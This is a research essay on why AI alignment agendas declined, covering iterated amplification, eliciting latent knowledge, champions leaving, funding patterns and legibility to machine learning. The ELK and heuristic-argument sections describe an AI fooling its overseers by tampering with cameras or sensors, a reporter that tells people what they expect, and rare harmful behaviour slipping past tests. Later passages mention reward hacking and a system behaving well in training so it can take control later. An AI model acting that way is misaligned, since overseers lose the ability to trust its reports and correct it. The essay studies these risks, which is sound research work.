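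This version abandons the goal of measuring impact without reference to values. The smaller models supply the notion of a bad effect that Lindner and colleagues had found missing, because language models can roughly identify what people object to. The method still needs a safe action for comparison. Overman and Bayati also warn that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average rate and has to observe violations to adjust.

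### Justified displacement and loss of attention

A new technology is a good reason to drop an idea if the idea's central assumption doesn't hold for the new systems. If the assumption still holds, the technology has only drawn attention away from the idea, although researchers may have had other good reasons to drop it.

Attempts to write out human values by hand assumed that a machine would have only the information its designers gave it. This is false of language models, so researchers were right to stop. Language models did not make assistance games irrelevant, because these games assume that the user knows the goal and the assistant doesn't, which is true of almost every conversation with a chatbot. Companies had good reason to choose RLHF in 2022 because it was cheaper and worked well enough, but that didn't show that an assistant's uncertainty about its user had stopped mattering.

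Whether new technology displaced impact measures is harder to judge, because the answer has changed. Impact measures assume that an agent's reward leaves out things people care about, and that the agent will disregard whatever its reward leaves out. Neither assumption seemed to fit a chatbot in 2022, which had learned from human writing and from people's ratings of whole answers. An agent trained to pass automatic tests is much closer to what Turner had in mind, because the tests don't measure most of what the user wants and the agent sometimes disregards it. Turner's original AUP formula is still impractical for such an agent, but the problem it addressed now occurs in practice.

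Neural networks went through a similar change. They depended on cheap parallel computation, which was unavailable in 1985 but available by 2012. Researchers who drop an idea because of new technology should therefore record which assumption failed, so that others can tell whether it later becomes true.

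## Dependence on a single champion

An agenda depends on a single champion if most of the work would stop once one researcher lost interest or changed jobs. RLHF drew attention away from both iterated amplification and assistance games. But Paul Christiano, who invented amplification, had also moved on to other problems by 2021, and few others continued the work.

One sign that an agenda depends on a single champion is that colleagues, students and rivals rarely publish on it without the founder. It is a weaker sign that one person or group wrote most of the papers, since founders usually write most of the early papers on any idea. The best evidence comes after the founder leaves. If others continue the work, the agenda did not depend on that person. If they stop, the agenda's troubles may have caused the departure rather than the reverse, since founders tend to leave when they lose hope.

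The founder of an agenda may also be the only person who can explain it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* came from a reader who had been very confused about Christiano's work, and who wrote the guide only after "clarifying with Paul many times over". Outsiders who need this much help to understand an idea are unlikely to develop it on their own.

### How amplification works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for training AI on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge, such as designing a transit system. The method starts with a person and a model that at first answers at random.

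1. H receives a question and splits it into smaller ones, which copies of X answer.
2. H combines these into an answer to the original question. H and the copies together are called Amplify(H, X).
3. X learns to predict the answers that Amplify(H, X) gives.
4. The cycle repeats with the improved X.

A second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, so that H doesn't have to take part every time.

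In one experiment, X had to work out where an item in a list of 64 would end up after the same shuffle was repeated up to 64 times. H could look up the result of a single shuffle. Once X had learned those results, H could find the result of two shuffles by asking X twice. Once X had learned to answer for two shuffles, H could find the result of four the same way. After six doublings, X could answer for 64 shuffles directly.

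X learned this and four similar tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though with about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the experiments used a hand-written program as H, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

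### Whether trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole

Christiano hoped that amplification would be safe because it would imitate a trustworthy person with trustworthy assistants. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2018 that a system does not inherit the good intentions of its parts. For example, thousands of honest clerks might each work for a day and see only a small piece of a problem. If they design a new AI using mathematics that none of them understands, no clerk can tell whether it is dangerous, so their honesty is no protection. If they use only what they understand, they may never produce the design. Richard Ngo broadly agrees in *What just happened?* that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the parts.

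Christiano accepted that a system built from honest parts might not be honest. He replied that particular kinds of optimisation inside systems make them dangerous, and that he hoped to combine weak agents without introducing those kinds. He also agreed that X would never imitate people perfectly, so a stronger system would have to inspect the reasoning of a weaker one. He thought the main disagreement was over how far people can break up difficult thinking, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. The 2018 experiments couldn't settle it because they used only problems that a program could split.

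### From amplification to latent knowledge

Christiano was more influenced by a different objection, which he remembers discussing at a workshop around 2016. A model can learn to translate a language by training on millions of sentences. A person who knows only English can't match this by splitting "translate this sentence" into smaller questions, because the knowledge comes from patterns across all those sentences. The assistants answering the smaller questions would have to repeat the learning process, and its intermediate results may be too large for them to store.

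In *My research methodology*, Christiano applied the same reasoning to an AI that learns how the world works from videos. The AI may be able to predict what is happening off camera, for instance on a hacked computer. If H and the assistants can't recover this knowledge, they may approve a plan that looks good only because it tampers with the camera. Christiano rejects a method if he can think of any plausible way it could produce an AI that deceives its users and resists correction, even if he doesn't know how likely this is. He put the chance of finding a method that passes this test at 25–50%.

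His next proposal, imitative generalisation, was to search for a model of the world that people could understand and use to make the same predictions as the AI. It failed his test too, because the AI might use concepts unlike any that people have. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) then isolated the remaining problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show after each possible plan. People choose the plan whose predicted video they like best. A thief's plan to replace the diamond with a fake might look perfect on video, although the AI must in some sense represent the theft to predict what the camera will show.

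The task is to train a "reporter", which reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on cases in which they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- A direct translator reports what the AI knows.
- A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so researchers can't tell from the training data which one they have. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse because training then favours the simulator. If people label 1,000 videos and a trick fools them in 10, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990.

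Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress towards a solution or understand why the problem was hard. That year, the Alignment Research Center turned to heuristic explanations, also called heuristic arguments, which are mathematical but less rigorous than proofs. Its researchers hoped to find out why the AI predicts a picture of a diamond. Normally, it does so because the diamond is there. If it makes the prediction for a different reason in a new case, people can treat the prediction as suspicious without translating all of the AI's concepts.

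A heuristic argument may treat two events as independent until someone finds a connection. Suppose a network does something harmful only if two internal conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in 1,000. The first estimate is that the harm occurs once in a million inputs. At that rate, a test on 10,000 random inputs would have a 99% chance of missing it. If researchers then find that the conditions have a common cause, they revise the estimate upwards. The Alignment Research Center has described its work as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification (proving that a program behaves as intended).

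### Why amplification declined

Christiano lost interest in amplification before he left OpenAI, so his departure does not explain it. He led the company's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He has written that until mid-2017 he thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes, but that by early 2018 he believed it needed fundamental extra ingredients. He could also have continued the work at the Alignment Research Center, but chose a different problem.

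RLHF's success also came late. OpenAI published InstructGPT in 2022, after Christiano had turned to latent knowledge, but RLHF had been competing with amplification for researchers' time since 2017. Christiano says his views on amplification changed little for a while, largely because he had stopped doing theory to help get applied work going. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said RLHF interested him as the most basic method. He was still keen on having AI help people with harder judgements, but he listed this among other people's research.

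The objection about inaccessible knowledge best explains when Christiano stopped, since his doubts grew as he understood it better. But *My research methodology* applies it to debate as well, and researchers have continued to work on debate, including its main advocate, Geoffrey Irving. Christiano recalls that Irving was probably never as worried about these problems, partly because Irving wanted a method good enough to work in practice.

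This makes dependence on Christiano an important part of the explanation. He judged amplification by a standard it could not meet, and nobody with a less demanding standard took over as its advocate. Amplification did have other contributors, including Evan Hubinger of MIRI, who developed variants of it. Many of the methods in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) use its basic framework. In one, X imitates the person and assistants as before, and the same team also inspects X from time to time during training. But these were designs on paper, and a company that wanted a better chatbot could use RLHF without them.

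### The next step after RLHF

Ngo says that Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike presented RLHF as preparation for more ambitious methods of supervising AI, but that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". Instead, their work helped to make language models commercially useful. He points out that Christiano's safety arguments for amplification relied on imitation, while the language-model papers added reinforcement learning because it improved performance. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither went very far.

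Ngo worked at OpenAI and now regrets how readily he trusted its leaders, so his account is partly self-criticism. He may also understate the work that followed. Anthropic's researchers replaced some human feedback with AI feedback, which resembles amplification in that a model helps to supervise its successor. Ngo replies that this hands the checking to AI without giving people a reliable way to verify the result. He accepts that debate has produced substantive theoretical results but has not seen a major insight in them.

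He is right that the hoped-for guarantees have not arrived. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, describes how good performance in debate training could be evidence that a system is aligned, but states that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. The original justification may still have been sincere, since the next step may have been much harder than RLHF. But without those guarantees, RLHF's success is not evidence for the larger plan that was supposed to follow it.

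### When leaders leave

OpenAI's Superalignment team lost both its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, in May 2024. They had announced in 2023 that they would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, largely by building an automated alignment researcher. The team's best-known experiment, by Collin Burns and colleagues, trained a strong model on the answers of a much weaker one. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 90% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 84% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 24 of the 30 missing points, or 80% of the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5 after training on answers from a model no better than GPT-2. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people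 would prefer.

OpenAI disbanded the team within days of the resignations. Leike wrote that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power, so the team's difficulties began before he left. He moved to Anthropic to work on the same problems. The team depended on its leaders and its employer's support, but the research topic did not. Five months later, *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding et al., 2024) combined several weak models to supervise a stronger one, and cited other groups' work on the theory of weak-to-strong generalisation and its use with images. Part of the funding came from US government research agencies, which had no stake in the future of OpenAI's team.

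Irving has pursued debate through several jobs. He co-wrote the original proposal at OpenAI, then moved to DeepMind, where he also helped start the company's first large language model and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. He later joined the UK AI Security Institute and helped found Sequent in 2026. Debate has benefited greatly from his advocacy, but others continued the work after he left OpenAI and DeepMind. Beth Barnes was studying debate at OpenAI when AXRP interviewed her in 2021, and Google DeepMind still has researchers working on it.

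Sequent plans to have 40–80 staff within two years and study several approaches at once, including debate and heuristic arguments. Research directors will have substantial freedom and report to Irving. This should make Sequent less dependent on any one idea, though it could still depend heavily on him.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) faced a similar test when Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. One of its researchers wrote that ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since 2022. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the agenda changed so much over about 15 months that two earlier public accounts leave out much of what ARC's researchers now consider central. One of those accounts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, discusses the difficulty of finding suitable explanations at all. ARC has also launched a public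 contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds, to improve its methods for estimating how randomly constructed networks behave.

These are mostly insiders' judgements of their own progress, and Christiano was not entirely absent, since the Alignment Research Center lists him as a contributor to some recent joint work. But other people were running the organisation and changing its methods. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano announced that he was back as executive director and would spend the next six months mainly on the same agenda, with Jacob Hilton staying on as vice-president of research. Work on heuristic arguments, unlike work on amplification, continued after he left, probably because he left behind a funded organisation whose staff were already doing it.

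Christiano's public writing was hard to replace. In the discussion of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one reader recalled that Christiano had largely stopped commenting online when he joined the government. Another often wondered what Christiano would think of a new idea but didn't know whose posts to read instead. That reader thought of Irving, but he posted much less.

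A champion can also withdraw support without leaving the field. Alexander Turner did this when he publicly called his own impact measure pointless for aligning advanced AI. It is less clear whether he withdrew support for shard theory, because he moved to newer topics that kept some of its ideas. David Dalrymple founded the British government's Safeguarded AI programme to develop AI whose actions come with mathematical guarantees of safety. When he sharply reduced his estimate of the risk of extinction in 2026, he weakened one argument for the programme's urgency but gave no evidence about whether such guarantees are possible. Other researchers should respond differently when a founder becomes less worried than when a founder finds a flaw in the method. The founder can show them the flaw, but becoming less worried mainly changes the founder's view of how much the method matters.

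### When star scientists die

None of these cases isolates the effect of losing a champion, because champions choose when to leave. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin avoided this problem in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They defined the small fields in which each scientist had worked using PubMed's method for finding related articles in its database of medical research. They then compared publications in these fields before and after the death with publications in similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

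After a star died, the star's collaborators published much less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and within roughly five years they had made up for the collaborators' decline. Their new papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most of these scientists came from other fields and had not competed directly with the star. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used control over grants or journals to keep them out. Outsiders apparently preferred not to challenge a leading figure. They were also less likely to enter if the star's collaborators held influential positions or the field was closely knit.

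The study suggests that losing a champion can help research on a problem even when it hurts the champion's approach. Weak-to-strong generalisation partly fits this pattern, since university groups were publishing on it soon after OpenAI's team broke up. But those groups had started work before the team's leaders resigned, and the leaders had already published their method and offered grants to outsiders, so the resignations may not have encouraged anyone to enter the field.

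Few outsiders replaced Christiano in work on amplification, and far fewer people could have done so than in the life sciences. Many thousands of life scientists in neighbouring fields already have laboratories, salaries and relevant skills, and can respond when a topic opens up. Alignment had perhaps a few hundred full-time researchers in the early 2020s, and many of them had learned about amplification from Christiano himself. In a field that small, a champion may attract more people to a topic than they deter.

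A living champion can also influence a topic after leaving it. Christiano explained publicly why he thought amplification was insufficient, which gave newcomers a reason to stay away that a star's death would not have. He could also come back, as he did to the Alignment Research Center. Even if outsiders eventually replace an alignment champion, five years may be too long to wait. The systems they study can change completely in that time; ChatGPT, for example, did not exist five years before December 2026.

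## Funding

Most alignment researchers outside the AI companies depend on grants, and one funder supplies most of the grant money. Any idea that disappears may therefore have been abandoned because its researchers lacked funding. The Alignment Research Center's work continued after Christiano left in 2024 partly because the centre kept paying its staff.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts all AI safety grants for 2024 at $111 million. Open Philanthropy gave $64 million of this, or 57%, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the next largest share, $13 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its own spending that year at $168 million, but this figure also covers security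 and efforts to bring people into the field. On the same basis, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

The table uses estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, many of them best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
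| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Smaller funds | About $19 million | At least $30 million |

If the forecasts are right, Coefficient Giving's share will fall from about 72% to 56%, but its judgement affects more money than these shares suggest. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, got about 40% of its income from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Coefficient Giving also directed over $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

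Grant totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own researchers. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated this spending at $32 million a year for four companies, by multiplying the number of safety staff by their average salary and doubling the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. That figure is probably far too low now. Arb Research counted 500 or more people working on iterative alignment in 2025. If they earned $300,000 each, that agenda alone would cost $300 million a year by the same method, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving's commitments to the field.

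### Withdrawal, growth elsewhere and anticipation

Funding can cause researchers to abandon an idea in at least three ways. The simplest is withdrawal, in which a funder stops paying and the researchers have to stop working on the idea. If withdrawal is the cause, funding must fall before research activity does.

An agenda can also lose people when salaries rise elsewhere. For example, if a non-profit has a steady grant of $2 million a year and each researcher costs it twice their salary, it can employ ten people at $100,000 each. If competition from companies forces it to pay $150,000, it can employ only six or seven. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it supports to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete. In a recent online discussion, one participant estimated that a job improving AI's abilities would pay ten times their current income.

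Researchers may abandon an idea because they expect funders to reject it, which is harder to detect than an actual rejection. Suppose a researcher thinks a theoretical project would be worth twice as much as an experiment, but expects a 10% chance of a grant for the theory and a 30% chance for the experiment. If the experiment is worth 1, applying for it has an expected value of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the theory. The researcher proposes the experiment, and the funder never rejects the theoretical project because nobody submits it. Work on the theory can decline without any visible change in its funding.

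### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

MIRI is the best-documented case of withheld funding, because Open Philanthropy published its reasons for limiting its grant. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but instead gave $500,000 for one year.

MIRI chose five recent results in agent foundations for review. Eight academics and four technical advisers assessed them, and an Open Philanthropy employee spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20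 years.

The advisers were Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah, who had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so they already favoured a different approach. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. But Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

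Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI at all: its assessment might be wrong, few traditional funders would support such research, and the field needed people who expected standard methods to fail. It chose an amount that it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It said it would probably need a stronger case for the research, or another kind of success, to continue its support after two years.

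In October 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher from outside MIRI. An unpublished version of that result had been among the five in 2016. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but now thought it had a real chance of being extremely valuable. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years. A committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgements. The largest grant came in April 2020, when MIRI (2020) announced $7.7 million over two years. Open Philanthropy was then covering roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget.

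MIRI gave up its main research programme eight months later, when its finances were sound. Its funding had risen before it cut back the work, so a loss of funding does not explain the decision. The smaller grant of 2016 may have left MIRI with several fewer researchers for about a year, but the organisation was still growing. It had more than a year's spending in reserve, and MIRI (2016) called the $500,000 grant its largest to date and planned to double its research team.

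MIRI also does not seem to have changed its research in anticipation of what Open Philanthropy would fund. In 2016 Open Philanthropy worried about MIRI's lack of experience with machine learning and thought it might rate a newer, more practical agenda more highly. A year later MIRI instead began its private search for an alternative to gradient descent, and Open Philanthropy kept increasing its grants.

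### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By August it had given AI safety projects about $32 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The Long-Term Future Fund had spent only about $10 million on AI safety since it started in 2017. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and many people who had received grants after 11 August had to return the money.

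New funders replaced only part of the lost funding. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that four new grantmakers expected to commit a combined $8.5–9.7 million in 2023. Some of this was for other causes, and it was unclear how much of it was additional money.

Some projects may have stopped because they lost their FTX grants, but FTX's collapse doesn't explain the decline of any of the ten ideas listed at the start. Iterated amplification, impact measures and MIRI's 2017 programme had all lost their main advocates or been stopped by the summer of 2022, before the collapse. Sparse autoencoders and weak-to-strong generalisation attracted most of their researchers after it. The fund lasted only nine months, too short for a whole agenda to come to depend on it. The collapse may have mattered more to newcomers with unfinished projects, but Arb Research's reviews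 began too late to record which of those projects disappeared.

A future collapse could do more damage, because much of the field's new money depends on the value of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, and Anthropic has since done so.

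Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft cited Claude's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure might be higher. Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI. The other large funders could still pay when FTX failed, but a crash in AI shares could hit most of them at once. Another commenter suggested that safety funding would matter much less if AI progress had stalled.

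### Theorists who struggled to raise money

MIRI stopped paying its agent foundations team in 2024 because of its leaders' judgement about the team's progress. Effort fell after the funding ended, and the cut imposed the leaders' judgement on researchers who wanted to continue.

The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague studies, among other things, agents made up of smaller agents. One of its members says it had trouble keeping people and raising money between 2023 and 2025. In early 2023 the group discussed why language models were weak at long tasks and how to improve them, for example by giving them somewhere to write notes. It decided not to publish these ideas because they might speed up AI development, and continued its theoretical work. The member thinks the group might have grown faster, and its members become richer and better known, if it had made the other choice.

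The group's funding increased in 2026, and the group is now growing reasonably fast. A lack of money seems to have limited its size but not made it abandon its subject. Better-paid work elsewhere could also explain its trouble keeping staff. The evidence comes from one insider, who was arguing at the time that the field gives people too little credit for holding back.

### How a list of topics sets an agenda

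Many funders publish calls for proposals that describe the work they would like to support. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million in early 2025 for work in 21 areas. It marked eight as favourites, including tests of AI control, experiments on models that pretend to be aligned, and practical uses of interpretability. It set a high bar for three areas: more transparent kinds of language model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy advised applicants to choose a different area if they could.

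Someone who wanted to study tiling agents would probably have had to apply under conceptual work or moonshots, or outside the list. Not all theory was at a disadvantage, since one of the favourite topics was estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a network's internal structure, which is close to the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic explanations.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of research topics was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and said it was not a ranking of what mattered most. But an applicant who needs a salary has good reason to follow it. Researchers then write more papers on the listed topics, evaluators learn more about them, and the next call for proposals is likely to include them again. The other topics attract few good proposals, which can make them look unpromising.

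People outside the funder can also influence the list. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a training placement with the funder's technical grantmakers, in which trainees review the literature and consult outside experts before writing sections of future calls. They also approach possible applicants about important neglected work. This could correct some of the bias, though in a literature review they will learn more about topics that people have already published on.

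Sparse autoencoders are a partial test of how much such a list influences research. The 2025 call asked for ways to find a model's features beyond sparse autoencoders, a few weeks before Google DeepMind published its disappointing results on them. The call's top interpretability topic was work on useful and realistic tasks, the same priority that DeepMind's team announced in December. The call may have encouraged that change or simply reflected what researchers were already saying, and work on sparse autoencoders continued after it.

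Money alone may not be enough to establish a research agenda. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in outside grants for topics that included weak-to-strong generalisation, but two years later weak-to-strong generalisation was still a small research area.

The form of a grant can also favour some topics. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service, for work on models with public weights. Its suggested topics include alignment failures and the measurement of risk. Researchers can use the credits to train models, but not to cover living costs while doing theoretical work. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers money for a wider range of work, with up to $5 million or more per project for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks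 of frontier AI.

### Governments and a new interest in theory

Some of the newer public money goes to mathematics. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the government's science department, launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million from the institute and partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's AI Safety Institute. The project invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on formal verification and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, in the British government's Safeguarded AI programme.

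Coefficient Giving has moved in the same direction. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that plans to expand rigorous alignment research. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Theoretical research in general is therefore not short of funding in 2026, although this money may not reach the older agendas.

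### A shortage of applicants

Funders have a reasonable defence against the charge that they underfund good ideas. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for a careful review of work it doubted, supported that work anyway in case the review was wrong, and gave much more when better evidence appeared. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it admitted that it had been slow to act on the growing value of technical safety research and said it was catching up. It described its share of the field's philanthropy as "concentrated" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

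Coefficient Giving now says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. In September 2026, it launched *Project Tailwind*, a search for people to found new organisations that would work on critical problems "that no one owns". Coefficient Giving still expects to turn down many good proposals, and says its staff's time is the main limit on how much it can achieve.

A funder can be short of applicants while researchers are short of money, because the grants it wants to make may be much larger than the ones they need. Coefficient Giving has made most of its grants above $20 million in 2026, and its staff can move more money per hour by considering large proposals. A theorist who has lost a job may need only a year's salary. The Long-Term Future Fund's median grant for AI safety was $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates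 that the Long-Term Future Fund gave $3 million in 2025 and warns that its payments may be delayed. Manifund gave $6 million in 234 grants, an average of about $26,000. Together these two funds supplied less than 2% of the year's listed total.

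## Legibility to mainstream machine learning

Research that machine-learning specialists find easy to understand and judge has an advantage, even if it isn't the research that alignment most needs. A theorist who needs a year's salary has to persuade a funder that the work is going well, which is easier with a published paper, a better benchmark score or some other result that an outsider can check. Employers, conference reviewers and students choosing a subject look for the same kind of evidence.

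Alignment researchers of the mid-2010s wanted machine learning specialists to join them, but few were interested. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who says that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe". Researchers learned to choose their explanations with this audience in mind. Anca Dragan, one of the inventors of assistance games, started working on alignment in 2015, when the paperclip example was becoming popular. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, she presents the account of the danger that she has found easiest to agree on with other people. She also finds it fairly convincing, so an explanation that people readily accept may still be a good one.

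### What "Concrete Problems" kept and left out

Dario Amodei and five co-authors wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for machine-learning researchers. Their subject was accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, which tended to make discussion speculative and imprecise. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems and suggested experiments on each.

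| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the concern came from | A suggested experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase to clean faster | The argument that an optimiser sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out | Give an agent a simple task in a room full of vases |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it no longer sees it | The fear that an agent will seize control of its own reward signal | Let an agent distort what it perceives |
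| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object | The difficulty of teaching a machine what people want | Hide the reward from the agent most of the time |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Existing research on reinforcement learning | Build simulated worlds with avoidable disasters |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from an office on a factory floor | Existing research on statistics and machine learning | Test whether a speech recogniser knows when noise makes it unreliable |

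The first three problems were older alignment concerns, restated so that a student could start an experiment within weeks. Machine-learning researchers had already been publishing on the last two for years.

None of the five was about how an agent that rewrites itself can trust its successor, which MIRI was then studying, how to design an agent that accepts being switched off, or how a system might behave well during training so that it can take control later. The list also left out the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own, but this omission was more innocent, because researchers had no standard account of how that might happen until *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). The paper distinguishes the goal a system is optimised for from any goal the system itself optimises for.

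Restating a concern could also make it easier to satisfy. The original worry about side effects was that a very powerful optimiser would find a disastrous shortcut its designers had not imagined. In a test room full of vases, the designers have already imagined the damage, so success there is weak evidence that a method would stop such an optimiser.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) updated the list in "Concrete Problems" (2016), treating alignment as one of four problems, alongside making systems robust, monitoring them and reducing the hazards of deploying them. Two of its co-authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, calls "Concrete Problems" and Paul Christiano's 2016 post on prosaic alignment foundational texts of an increasingly empirical field, and suggests that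 people adopted Christiano's approach but forgot his arguments for it.

### Wentworth's selection model

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because he can see there. Wentworth's explanation does not require anyone to be dishonest:

1. It is very hard to measure how much a piece of research improves humanity's chance of survival, but easy to see whether it produces results.
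2. Some problems produce visible results much sooner than others.
3. Researchers who get results tend to stay and keep their funding. Those who don't tend to leave.
4. Most of the field therefore ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they are the important ones.

He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets some small results, and stays in alignment research, even though Alice may have understood her problem better than Bob understood his.

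Wentworth gives no figures, but suppose 100 people work on each of two topics, one easy and one hard, and a year's work does the same amount of good on either. Each year, a researcher has an 80% chance of producing something visible on the easy topic and a 40% chance on the hard one. Half of those who produce nothing visible leave, so the easy topic keeps 90% of its researchers each year and the hard topic keeps 70%.

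| After | Easy topic | Hard topic | Hard topic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 year | 90 | 70 | 44% |
| 3 years | 73 | 34 | 32% |
| 5 years | 59 | 17 | 22% |

Whether newcomers reduce the imbalance depends on which topic they choose. If 40 people join each year and split evenly between the topics, the hard topic's share falls only to 34%. If they choose topics in the same proportions as the people already there, it still falls to 22%. If someone needs five years on the hard topic to understand it properly, 83 of the original 100 will leave before then.

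Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, is studying how to elicit an AI's knowledge when she realises that it might tamper with the sensors people use to check it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She may later justify the switch by saying that her work is a useful partial step, or that future AIs will handle the hard part. Most often, according to Wentworth, people in her position don't think about it, because everyone around them treats their work as useful.

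Wentworth thinks AI companies select among theories of alignment, because a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI first will prefer a safety adviser whose views allow it. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, who he says often see a way into the hard problems, and letting them form a largely separate community.

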